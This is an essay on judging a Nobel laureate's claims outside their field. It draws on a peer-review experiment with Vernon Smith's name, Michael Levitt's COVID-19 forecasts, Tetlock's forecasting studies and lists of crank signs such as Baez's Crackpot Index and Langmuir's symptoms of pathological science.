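A journal's acceptance of a paper seems to be weaker evidence that the paper is sound when its author is a laureate than when the author is unknown. Laureates' defenders often cite acceptance as a sign that specialists checked the work and found it sound. The evidence for the difference is an experiment that Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) describe in *Nobel and novice*. It used a finance paper by two of the team, Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 prize in economic sciences, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports.

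Each version of the paper named Smith, Inoua or nobody as its author. Some of the invitations also named an author, which affected who agreed to review. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith and 30.7% when it named nobody. Huber and colleagues therefore based their main comparison on the 313 reports from people whose invitation had named nobody.

Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejecting the paper when it carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name, and 65% when it carried Inoua's. About 21% recommended accepting the version with Smith's name as it stood, compared with 2% for each of the other versions. Reviewers also thought the conclusions were better supported when they saw Smith's name, although the argument was identical.

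Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because Smith would never learn who had written which report. The team suspects a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one thing about a person raises one's opinion of everything else about them. Reviewers may also have reasoned, sensibly, that a laureate's papers are usually good. Their approval would then partly reflect the prize, so someone who counted both as evidence would be counting the prize twice.

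A famous author's name can make passing peer review much weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose that reviewers who don't know who the author is reject 30% of sound papers and 70% of unsound ones. A sound paper is then about 2.3 times as likely to pass as an unsound one. If a famous name halves both rejection rates, as it roughly did in the experiment, reviewers pass 85% of sound papers and 65% of unsound ones, and the ratio falls to 1.3. A rejection would be as informative as before.

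We can't tell from the experiment whether these figures are realistic, because it used only one paper and nobody knows how good that paper was. The reviewers who saw Smith's name may have been too kind, or the others too harsh. Some reviewers may also have reacted to the nationality they guessed from the names, not just to fame. All the reviewers knew they were taking part in a study, though not what it was testing.

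Smith was also writing within his own discipline, and the paper wasn't fringe. Reviewers might be less impressed by a physicist's paper on vitamins, or might reject a wild claim no matter who made it.

### Can a good argument replace authority?

Reviewers who had judged the argument perfectly would have had no use for the name. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this point in general terms, writing that argument "screens off" authority. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts tend to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that good arguments exist. Once you have the arguments themselves, you no longer need the clue:

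P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the path slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it's night, the chance of a slippery path is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it's night doesn't change it, because the time only helps you guess whether the sprinkler is on.

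A non-expert can judge a claim by its argument alone, regardless of who makes it, only if they can check every step and the argument includes everything important that the expert knows. Yudkowsky accepts that neither condition ever holds completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of evidence on the other side, and some steps depend on a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. He would still give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also says he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case the algebra was enough to decide who was right.

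Short arguments meet these conditions best. For example, a reader who knows that even an ice age looks small on the temperature scale Ivar Giaever used can see that his argument for a stable climate fails, despite his Nobel Prize in physics. This refutes only his argument, since his conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

Accepting a laureate's argument because you can't find anything wrong with it is much riskier. Kary Mullis's doubts about HIV could sound convincing to someone who didn't know about the haemophilia studies, and a reader wouldn't have learned of them from his argument. A non-expert can't check a case built on hundreds of studies in an afternoon, and one who tries will mostly be relying on whoever chose the studies they see.

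### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should trust their own impressions much less than they do. Lewis thinks that on nearly every question, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any other equally capable person, and give much more weight to the opinions of people who know the subject better.

Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and would settle on 60%. Lewis says Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since Adam's judgement isn't more accurate just because it's his. When one person is a specialist, the compromise should be much closer to the specialist's view. Lewis compares a layperson's opinion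 to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and someone who can read the clock gains nothing by averaging in the sundial's time.

Lewis responds to the common objection that the experts are biased by asking, "How are you better?" Someone who says that politics distorts economists' judgement must show that it distorts their own judgement less, and by enough to make up for knowing less economics. Lewis adds that most crackpots have a story about persecution to explain why the mainstream ignores them.

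If you think you have evidence the experts have missed, Lewis suggests showing it to them. If it is strong, it should change many of their minds. This is a fair test of a laureate's claim, provided the specialists get enough time. Many earth scientists accepted the asteroid impact as the evidence grew. Cancer specialists saw Pauling's evidence and were not persuaded.

Lewis also gives rough estimates of about 1 in 100,000 for the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred and 1 in a million for the chance that extrasensory perception exists. The physicist Brian Josephson has defended both ideas, but a likelihood ratio of 5 for his support would raise the chances only to about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000.

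If everybody deferred to the experts, nobody would correct the experts' mistakes. A reader's comment on the forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrates this with a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People announce their guesses in turn, and each guess is a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the right answer. If 100 people each give 90% of the weight to the average so far, the first person's observation makes up 66% of the final average, compared with 1% if nobody deferred.

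Lewis recommends keeping two opinions and labeling them. The first is how the evidence looks to you, which is usually more useful to share. The second is what you believe after taking everyone else's views into account, and it is the one Lewis would have you act on. This fits Ballantyne's distinction between investigating a question and holding a confident opinion on it, though Lewis concedes that many researchers may find the two hard to keep separate.

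### The case for sometimes judging a field mistaken

Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* that Lewis's kind of modesty takes too little account of how particular institutions work. An amateur should hardly ever expect to beat the stock market, because thousands of professionals are looking for wrong prices and anyone who finds one can make money by correcting it. A central bank is different because outsiders can't correct its mistakes and its governors don't earn more when the economy does well.

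Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was costing the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. In 2013 a new governor began to expand the money supply dramatically. Yudkowsky reported that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3%, and he took this as confirmation of his view.

The example is weaker than Yudkowsky thought. Official figures show that the economy was growing before 2013, apart from the global recession a few years earlier, and that the trend didn't clearly change afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2% target for most of the following decade. The economist Scott Sumner, whose arguments had persuaded Yudkowsky, still believes the new policy helped but has called the figure of trillions excessive. So Yudkowsky may have backed the right economist but misjudged the size of the mistake and the evidence for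 it.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to have worked out the policy himself. In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), a chapter of his book, he says that picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts takes far less work than contributing something original, just as guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race is easier than winning it. Sumner had many other economists on his side, including Nobel laureates. A laureate with a fringe claim has almost no specialists on their side, so a non-expert who believes the claim is not picking a side in a dispute between experts.

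The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that it makes more sense to disagree with an institution when bad incentives stop it from acting on what its own experts know. Bad incentives can easily do this to a government agency, but they are much less likely to explain why thousands of researchers in rival laboratories would all hold the same mistaken belief.

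On most laureates' fringe claims, Lewis's rule and Yudkowsky's analysis of incentives lead to the same conclusion. A young virologist who proved that HIV was harmless would have become famous, so virologists had a strong incentive to find the mistake if there was one. Vitamin C is a better case for Yudkowsky's analysis. No company could patent the vitamin, so none had much reason to pay for large trials, and it was plausible in 1973 that doctors were neglecting a useful treatment. This was a good reason to run a trial, but it wasn't evidence that the treatment worked, and it became a much weaker reason once the Mayo Clinic had tested the vitamin.

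### When a consensus deserves less trust

People who look for a reason to distrust a field will always find one. Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy cynic could dismiss physicists' views on the Higgs boson by saying that academia is broken. Critics should therefore name a particular fault and make a prediction we can check. For example, if specialists are afraid to disagree in public, their answers to an anonymous survey should differ from what they publish.

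A consensus may rest on very little evidence. If every textbook cites the same two old studies, a flaw in those studies could mislead the whole field, much as flawed studies once supported the theory about hidden infections in the teeth. A field may also have paid little attention to the exact question. Lewis notes that public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. They might all give the same answer about nicotine without having studied it.

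People may enter a field because they already hold a belief that is common in it. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God, and Lewis suggests giving their agreement less weight for this reason. Parapsychologists' belief in telepathy should be given less weight for a similar reason.

Experts are also less reliable when they rarely find out whether they were right, as when they predict the effects of a social policy. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts suffer from much the same biases as novices and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts and hunches. It gives less reason to doubt a conclusion that several research groups have tested, because methods such as random assignment and coded samples are designed to keep researchers'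 biases from determining the result. Laureates have the same biases, and their claims outside their field often haven't been tested in this way.

Sometimes a reader is asking the wrong experts. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s who wants to know whether a bomb could be vastly more powerful than any existing one. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while the physicists building the atomic bomb knew the answer was yes. Part of a question may likewise belong to a laureate's own subject, as it did for Luis Alvarez. Lewis also suggests looking at what happens when the two groups talk. If the explosives experts who met the physicists changed their minds and no physicists did, that would be good evidence for believing the physicists.

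Finding a weakness in the consensus does not make the laureate's claim likely. Even if a reader gives the specialists' rejection no weight, the claim is then like a bold idea that nobody has examined, and most of those are false. If 1 in 100 such ideas is true, support from a laureate picked in advance would raise the claim's chance of being true from 1% to about 5%, whereas a newspaper report that some laureate supports it would raise that chance to only about 1.4%.

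## What can a laureate's past record tell you?

A Nobel Prize shows that a scientist was once right about something important, but not how often they are right, because the committees pick out one success and don't count the failures. That success also came in the laureate's own field. Research tends to have less impact the further scientists move from their previous work, a pattern called the pivot penalty, which suggests that success in one field is a poor guide to work far outside it.

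Track records may be the best of Goldman's five sources of evidence, but a useful one is hard to find. It would list dated claims from outside the laureate's field that are specific enough for someone else to check, and it would include the failures. Luis Alvarez had a very short record of this kind before he wrote about the dinosaurs. In the late 1960s he used cosmic rays to search for hidden chambers in the pyramid of Khafre at Giza. He found none in the part he could scan, and reported this in *Science* in 1970. A reader in 1980 could have learned from this that he published disappointing results, but one case isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

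### Michael Levitt's forecasts

Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 chemistry prize for computer models of complex chemical systems, left a much fuller record in 2020. He made public forecasts about COVID-19, often with numbers and dates. That February, he said, "I'm not an epidemiologist, but a structural biologist," in *Battle against the epidemic being won, says Nobel prizewinner* (The Nation, Thailand, 2020).

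He explained his method to The Stanford Daily (2020). He had noticed that deaths in China were growing by a smaller percentage each day, something like 30%, 26%, 22% and 18%, falling roughly in a straight line. The forecast depends almost entirely on whether that decline continues. If the percentage keeps falling by 4 points a day, growth ends within five days and the final toll is about 36% higher than on the day of the 18% figure. If the percentage gets stuck at 10%, the toll nearly doubles every week.

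| Date in 2020 | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | China's daily deaths will soon start to fall | They passed 100 a day, then fell from late February |
| 23 February | China will have about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths | 80,298 cases and 3,245 deaths by 16 March |
| 23 February | The epidemic is "likely" almost over in the whole world | About 1.8 million reported deaths by the end of the year |
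| 18 March | More than 10 deaths in Israel would be a surprise | 15 by 29 March, over 3,000 by the end of the year |
| 4 May | Sweden's deaths will probably stop because of herd immunity, perhaps at 5,000 or 6,000 | They levelled off near 5,800, then doubled by the end of January |
| 4 May | Deaths in the rest of the world will peak in 8 to 14 weeks | Daily deaths were higher in January 2021 |
| 4 May | Stanford will be back on campus in the autumn | Nearly all undergraduates studied remotely |
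| 25 July | COVID-19 in the US will be over in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 deaths | About 178,000 deaths by 25 August, and rising |
| After 25 August | There will be no winter wave "of any substance" | US deaths passed 3,000 a day in January |

Levitt became famous for forecasting China's total coronavirus cases and deaths. The Daily World's *Why this Nobel laureate predicts a quicker coronavirus recovery* (2020) calls the forecast "remarkably accurate". It was, but by 23 February China had already counted about 77,000 cases and 2,400 deaths, so he had to predict only the last few thousand cases and about 800 deaths. In April Wuhan added 1,290 deaths that it had missed, so he had matched the official count and not the true toll. His forecast of 1 February was more impressive, because deaths were still rising quickly then. In the report reproduced in Asia Society's *Coronavirus Updates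 with Michael Levitt*, he claimed in a single sentence that the epidemic was almost over in China and probably almost over everywhere.

A forecast's score can depend a lot on when someone judges it. A fair judge might have marked the Sweden forecast correct in September 2020.

A score of two right out of nine also overstates how much we know. Both successes concern China, and most of the failures come from the same assumption, that growth would keep slowing without much help. That assumption held in China under a strict lockdown and failed nearly everywhere else, so the table is closer to two tests of one idea than to nine separate tests.

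### His replies

Edmunds, in *Nobel laureate*, reported that Levitt had said on Israeli radio that he would be surprised by more than ten deaths, and "even five now with the restrictions". Israel then had 427 known cases and no deaths. Within two weeks it had 16 deaths, according to Kahana and Diaz (2020) in *Corona fatalities hit 16, Health Ministry predicts 150 serious cases*.

After the fifteenth death, he explained that by "people" he had meant people with many years left to live. The dead were 83 or 84 on average, and he said that losing all of them was like losing one 31-year-old in a scooter accident. The Jewish Press (2020) defended him on the grounds that Israel had fewer deaths than countries with a similar number of cases, such as Sweden, which had 110. That was true at the time, but it didn't make his forecast of the number of deaths in Israel correct.

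His later explanations changed the measure again. He told UnHerd that he was "certainly wrong" about Israel and should have talked about excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal level. He said Israel had a few hundred fewer deaths than normal if 2019 was the baseline. To his credit, he added that it had about 1,000 more if the baseline was 2017 or 2018. Because the result depends so much on the baseline, a forecast is hard to prove wrong when the forecaster can choose the baseline afterwards.

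He handled the American forecast better. He defined "over" in advance as a week in which deaths from all causes were back to normal, and he agreed to be interviewed once the date had passed. In that interview he said that deaths were still about 5,000 a week above the normal figure of about 55,000. He thought his mistake was giving a single number instead of a range. Only a very wide range would have helped, since the country's reported deaths doubled again by the end of the year.

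In Times Higher Education's *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt* (2023), Levitt regretted the July forecast but defended his general view. He said many victims had died only a month early. His own scooter comparison implied a loss of about three and a half years for each of the 15 dead, since a 31-year-old Israeli can expect to live about 52 more years. American life expectancy also fell by almost two years in 2020, far more than it would have if most victims had lost a month.

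### Were the epidemiologists any better?

Some specialists were badly wrong in the other direction. In late March the epidemiologist Gabi Barbash, a former head of Israel's Health Ministry, said the country might have 80,000 confirmed patients by Passover, but it had about 9,400 (Israel Hayom, 2020). Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned that a million Israelis could be infected within a month and that 10,000 might die in a "nightmare scenario" (Yasur Beit-Or, 2020, *'A million Israelis could become infected within a month,' PM warns*). A month later there were about 15,000 confirmed cases and fewer than 200 deaths.

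The Health Ministry had also expected deaths to grow by a factor of 1.25 a day, but the true factor was 1.15. Over two weeks, deaths would multiply by 23 at the expected rate and by 7 at the true rate.

These warnings are harder to judge than Levitt's forecasts because they described what could happen, and Israel tightened its restrictions soon afterwards. The same is true of the best-known forecast of the period. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans could die if nobody did anything to prevent it, a situation that never arose. Levitt told Times Higher Education that his own view would prove "much closer to what actually happened" than Ferguson's. By then, the official American toll was over 1.1 million, half of Ferguson's figure and more than six times Levitt's.

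Experts also made forecasts that were much too low. In early April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington forecast about 60,000 American deaths by 4 August, but there were over 150,000. Its model at the time fitted a smooth curve to the deaths so far, much as Levitt did. The method was bad whoever used it, so being an outsider doesn't explain Levitt's error.

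A fairer comparison would collect everybody's forecasts before the results are known. Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter did this in Britain in April 2020, with 140 experts and about 2,000 members of the public. The typical expert expected 30,000 British deaths from Covid-19 by the end of the year, and the reported total was about 75,000. Each person also gave ranges that they were 75% sure would contain the answers. The experts' ranges contained the answer 44% of the time and the public's only 12%, so the experts did better but were still far too confident.

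Levitt's errors alone therefore don't show that he was worse than a typical epidemiologist in the spring of 2020. He kept using the same assumption in July and August, after it had failed in March, and that counts against him more. He also complained that colleagues gave him nothing but "abuse", according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists* (2020). If they did, they treated him poorly, but that doesn't change the score.

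### Updating on a short record

Suppose 5% of laureates' fringe claims are true, and we give this starting figure the weight of 20 past claims. It's as if we had already seen the laureate make 20 such claims and get one right. Each new claim that someone has checked is then added to the count:

estimated success rate = (1 + number right) ÷ (20 + number checked).

If the laureate has made three earlier claims and all were wrong, the estimate falls only slightly, to 1/23, or about 4%, because we expected them to be wrong. If two of the three were right, it rises to 3/23, or 13%, so the next claim is still probably false. The laureate would need 18 successes in a row to bring the estimate up to 50%.

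We made up the weight of 20 to reflect how much we think laureates differ. If a few are right most of the time and the rest almost never, the starting figure should get less weight, because a short record tells us more about which kind a laureate is. With a weight of 4, two correct claims out of three would raise the estimate to 31%, and none correct would lower it to 3%.

Luck is a serious problem with records this short. Someone who is right 5% of the time has about a 0.7% chance of getting at least two out of three right. If 650 laureates each made three such claims, we'd expect about five of them to get at least two right by luck alone, and their supporters would quote those records. Conversely, someone who is right half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of getting all three wrong.

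The starting rate also has to suit the kind of claim. The 5% rate is for theories that nearly all experts reject, and a competent forecaster should do far better than that on questions about the next few weeks. If we start Levitt at 5% anyway, his two successes out of nine raise his estimate to 10%, which makes him look better than average.

### Scoring forecasts

Simply counting right and wrong answers ignores how sure the forecaster was. One common remedy is the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is

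(probability given − result)²,

where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Low scores are better. In an interview for Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalls that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, and the most overconfident gave up to 98%. She lost, so the first group scores 0.49 and the second 0.96. One election can't show that 70% was a bad estimate, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Over many forecasts, the average becomes informative.

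Tetlock's study used two related measures, which Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. *Calibration* is whether events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *Discrimination* is whether the forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A good forecaster needs both. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same for rainy and dry days.

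Levitt rarely gave probabilities, so we can't compute either measure for him. "I will be surprised" might mean 70% or 99%.

### Do experts forecast better in their own field?

Tetlock asked 284 experts on politics and economics for about 28,000 forecasts over roughly twenty years. A typical question had three possible answers. For example, a government could lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The average expert barely beat someone who gives each answer a one-third chance, and did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same.

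Experts did no better on their own speciality than on other people's. The blog post *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012) even reports that they did better outside it. Tetlock's comments to WNYC Studios suggest a possible reason. Experts with strong opinions and a preference for simple explanations got worse at long-term forecasts as they learned more, because they used their knowledge selectively to justify extreme predictions.

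*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the value "Ph.Ds, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes" add to political and economic forecasts is "disconcertingly close to zero". An attentive reader of a good newspaper does about as well. An election forecast therefore deserves no special weight for coming from a laureate or a professor of politics.

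Tetlock's study does not show that outsiders do as well as specialists in every subject. Its outsiders were something like an expert on Russia answering questions about Canada. The experts also easily beat the Berkeley undergraduates he tested, which people who quote the study tend to leave out. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock asked about disputed questions, not ones that experts agree on, such as whether the economy would grow by a million per cent. Specialist knowledge helps little where nobody can predict much, but it helps a great deal in judging whether a virus causes a disease.

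Style of thinking made more difference than field. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two styles: *hedgehogs* explain everything with one big idea, and *foxes* combine many small ones. Foxes made better forecasts and changed their minds more readily. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs about 59% as much as Bayes's rule required, and hedgehogs only 19%. Hedgehogs also made excuses, saying that they had nearly been right, that the event would still happen, or that it was better to err on the safe side. They still did worse when Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for some of these excuses.

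Later research suggests that forecasting skill is partly general. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a tournament, and Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast elections, wars, markets and other events. Each year the team picked out the best 2%, called superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, more than luck could explain. Most superforecasters weren't specialists in what they were forecasting, and a short training course made ordinary volunteers more accurate.

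A good record in one subject, if it is long enough, can be a reason to trust someone in another. The superforecasters had answered dozens of questions and learned the results within months. A laureate with a theory about cancer or consciousness usually has no such record, and the prize is not a substitute for one.

### Trusting people who were right before

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a way to assess disputed claims that could work without any forecasts. He thinks people who hold one unpopular view tend to hold others, some because they enjoy disagreeing and some because they reason well. To find the good reasoners, he would ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of disputed questions, including a few "slam-dunks" where he is sure of the answer. If the people who got those right were unusually likely to believe in, say, cold fusion, he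 would take cold fusion more seriously.

The idea is sensible and resembles what Tetlock's tournament did with questions that events had settled, but the slam-dunks are hard to choose. Yudkowsky's include atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Physicists haven't settled whether many worlds is correct, so a test that counts it as the right answer partly measures agreement with Yudkowsky. In a 2025 survey by *Nature*, 15% of the researchers who replied preferred many worlds and 36% preferred the older Copenhagen interpretation.

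Yudkowsky himself noted that his slam-dunk questions are abstract and resemble one another more than they resemble nutrition, and that adding questions from other subjects makes it more likely that one of his answers is wrong. A commenter added that once people know which answers count, they can give them just to look clever. Yudkowsky recommends relying mainly on the arguments and using this kind of evidence as "spice, not meat".

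Later evidence has weakened one of his own examples, his praise of the writer Gary Taubes for showing that nutrition scientists had ignored their own evidence. Taubes blames obesity on carbohydrates, and he later helped found an organisation that paid for part of a large trial. In 2018 the researchers reported that, among 609 adults, those on a low-carbohydrate diet had lost an average of 6.0 kg in a year and those on a low-fat diet 5.3 kg, a difference that chance could explain. The trial didn't test everything Taubes says, and both groups had cut down on sugar, but it didn't support Taubes's main claim.

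A laureate's past record is probably more useful as a warning than as a reason for trust. By 2010 Luc Montagnier had claimed that water keeps a trace of DNA. Anyone who knew this had reason to doubt his claims about the coronavirus ten years later, even without knowing any virology.

### Reading people who are often wrong

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander seems to recommend the opposite in his 2019 essay *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*. He imagines a box that prints scientific hypotheses, of which half are false and the other half are true and as important as relativity. He thinks the box would be the most valuable object in the world, and that it would still be extremely valuable if only 1 hypothesis in 1,000 were true, because testing ideas is easier than having them. He compares people with original ideas to this box. Isaac Newton discovered the law of gravity and also hunted for codes in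 the Bible, and physicists could use the law without wasting time on the codes.

The arithmetic supports him as long as testing is cheap. An idea is worth testing if

chance that it's true × value if true > cost of the test.

If a trial costs $2 million and a new cancer treatment would be worth $1 billion, the trial is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 0.2%. Pauling's claim about vitamin C easily met that standard in 1973. A 5% chance that it worked was a good reason for the National Cancer Institute to run a trial, but a patient who had to choose between vitamin C and chemotherapy with a 40% chance of working should have chosen chemotherapy.

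Alexander agrees that a person's past bad ideas are a reason to doubt their next one. He writes that if someone has had 99 stupid ideas and then a seemingly good one, you should suspect it has a flaw you haven't noticed. He also recommends textbooks to people who are new to a subject or can't tell when an author is wrong.

This exception covers most people who hear about a laureate's theory. One commenter, who had often used Alexander's argument, objected that unreliable thinkers can mislead readers for years, and that a community needs a way to warn its members about them. Alexander replied that he had been thinking more about books than about meeting people, and that he wished he had included more warnings. He admitted that gullible readers don't know they are gullible, so nobody can direct the advice only at readers who aren't.

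Yudkowsky's method is meant for deciding what to believe, and Alexander's for deciding whom to read, so someone can follow both. Tetlock found that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, even though their predictions were worse on average. His example is Winston Churchill, who warned about Nazi Germany as early as 1933 but also opposed self-government for India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler. Churchill was well worth reading in the 1930s, but the fact that he was right about Germany was no reason to believe him about India.

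## Do the usual signs of a crank pick out false claims?

Few laureates have made enough checkable claims outside their field for a track record to be much use. Readers who can't follow the science often use the quicker test of whether the person sounds like a crank. A *crank heuristic* is a rule for dismissing a claim from surface signs, without examining the argument. Scientists and writers have compiled several lists of these signs, mostly from experience with people who have no standing in science, so it isn't obvious that the lists work on laureates.

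### What the lists were for

Martin Gardner, an American writer on mathematics and science, published the article "The Hermit Scientist" in 1950. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002) credits him with launching the modern sceptical movement. His later book, *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, covered theories he thought newspapers and publishers were promoting irresponsibly.

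Gardner considered isolation the most important trait of cranks, who work outside the network of journals and colleagues in which scientists test each other's ideas. The other was a tendency to paranoia. Cranks think they are geniuses and other researchers are stupid or dishonest, and they believe in a campaign against them like the one against Galileo. They attack the most respected scientists, above all Einstein, and write in jargon they have often made up. Gardner didn't think they were all ignorant, and in a passage quoted in Leiter Reports' *On “Cranks”* (2010), he calls some of them "brilliant and well-educated".

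The mathematician Underwood Dudley studied a narrower group, trisectors, who think they can divide any angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. *Co dělat, když se objeví třetič* (Dudley 1985, the Czech translation of a 1983 article) draws on a collection of almost 200 attempts. The typical trisector is an old man who heard of the problem at school, knows little mathematics, and thinks "impossible" means that nobody has managed it yet. A retired official in Düsseldorf reported spending 12,000 hours on it. Dudley was advising mathematicians on how to handle trisectors' letters, which take up a lot of time. In 1951 an 82-year-old in Detroit sent his constructions to about 100 universities, institutions and individuals, and more than 60 replied.

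The physicist John Baez moderated an internet discussion group and became very good at spotting crackpots before he quit, according to a reprint of his list, *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*. NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993) printed an early version for users of computer bulletin boards. Baez's later version, *The Crackpot Index*, starts everyone at −5 points and adds 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for each favourable comparison of oneself to Einstein, and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. The index is partly a joke. It adds only 3 points for each outright inconsistency, so a theory could contradict itself 13 times and add fewer points than one comparison to Galileo. The logician Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased to see such a low penalty.

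Irving Langmuir, who won the 1932 chemistry prize, was interested in competent scientists who fool themselves. Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, the transcript of a talk from 1953, lists six symptoms:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause produces hardly any more.
2. The effect stays near the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to find.
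3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that contradict experience.
5. They answer criticism with excuses made up on the spot.
6. Their supporters grow to about half of those involved, then dwindle to almost none.

One of Langmuir's examples was an experiment at Columbia University in 1929. In a dark room, a researcher named Barnes counted faint flashes on a screen, each made by an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). He believed the particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, exact to a hundredth of a volt. Langmuir whispered to the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes. About half of the next twelve readings were right, as expected from guessing. When Langmuir told Barnes he had never measured anything, Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube.

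### The person, the text and the evidence

Isolation, claims of persecution and comparisons with Galileo describe the person making the claim. These signs are easy to notice and have some connection with error, because someone who works alone has nobody to catch mistakes. But a scientist whose correct paper has just been rejected may also feel persecuted.

Other signs are in the text, such as capital letters and misspelt names. The science writer Margaret Wertheim, who collects the theories of outsider physicists, noticed their "startling inattention to copy-editing", according to Physics World. A better test comes from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who looked at whether authors knew enough of what others had done, and especially how they had done it (Galbraith 2015, *Mathematics and Pseudoscience*). People who don't know this tend to repeat old mistakes, and their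 work takes much longer to check.

Writing style has become a less useful sign since people began writing with language models. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that complex, polished language is no longer a reliable sign of a good paper. In mathematics, computers can now check proofs, which can make the author's identity almost irrelevant. In a project that Terence Tao and colleagues described in 2025, contributors settled about 22 million questions in algebra, and a program called Lean checked the proofs. A mathematician can accept such a proof from a stranger after checking that the formal statement means what the stranger says it means.

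Langmuir's first two symptoms concern the evidence, so they bear more directly on whether a claim is true. When an effect is barely visible, observers can easily see what they expect. If the effect doesn't grow with its supposed cause, the observer may be producing it. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which he detected by looking at a dimly lit surface. He reported that bricks left in the sun gave off the rays, but that ten bricks had no more effect than one. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited him and secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark, Blondlot still got the same measurements.

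Even these signs can mislead. A member of Langmuir's audience pointed out that they would fit the theory of relativity, whose supporters relied on starlight bending near the Sun by less than a two-thousandth of a degree. Langmuir replied that he didn't want to depend on any single symptom, and that what mattered most was how quickly better measurements settled the question. Physicists at first doubted that X-rays were waves, but within three or four years they were measuring the wavelengths precisely. Langmuir's answer is sensible, but readers often have to wait for those measurements, and the sixth symptom doesn't help until the argument is nearly over.

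Many of the signs that concern evidence also take expertise to recognise. For example, Baez gives 10 points for claiming that quantum mechanics is fundamentally misguided "without good evidence". A reader who can tell whether the evidence is good doesn't need surface signs such as capital letters.

### A list as a diagnostic test

A list of crank signs works like a diagnostic test, with false claims in place of the disease. Suppose that 1 claim in 1,000 is right, and that the signs appear in 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. These numbers are invented. The signs are then absent from 10% of false claims and 70% of true ones, so their absence has a likelihood ratio of 70/10, or 7, in favour of the claim:

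posterior odds = (1 ÷ 999) × 7 = 7 ÷ 999, or about 1 to 143.

| Out of 10,000 claims | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the signs | 3 | 8,991 | 0.03% |
| Without the signs | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |

A claim that passes the test is seven times as likely to be right as the average claim, but still almost certainly wrong. So it may be worth reading someone who doesn't sound like a crank, but that is a poor reason to believe them.

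The test is better at saving time. A mathematician who reads only the claims without the signs will read 1,006 and find 7 that are right, or one in 144. Finding the other three would mean reading 8,994 more, about 3,000 for each. An expert with other work to do can reasonably stop after the first group, despite missing three correct claims.

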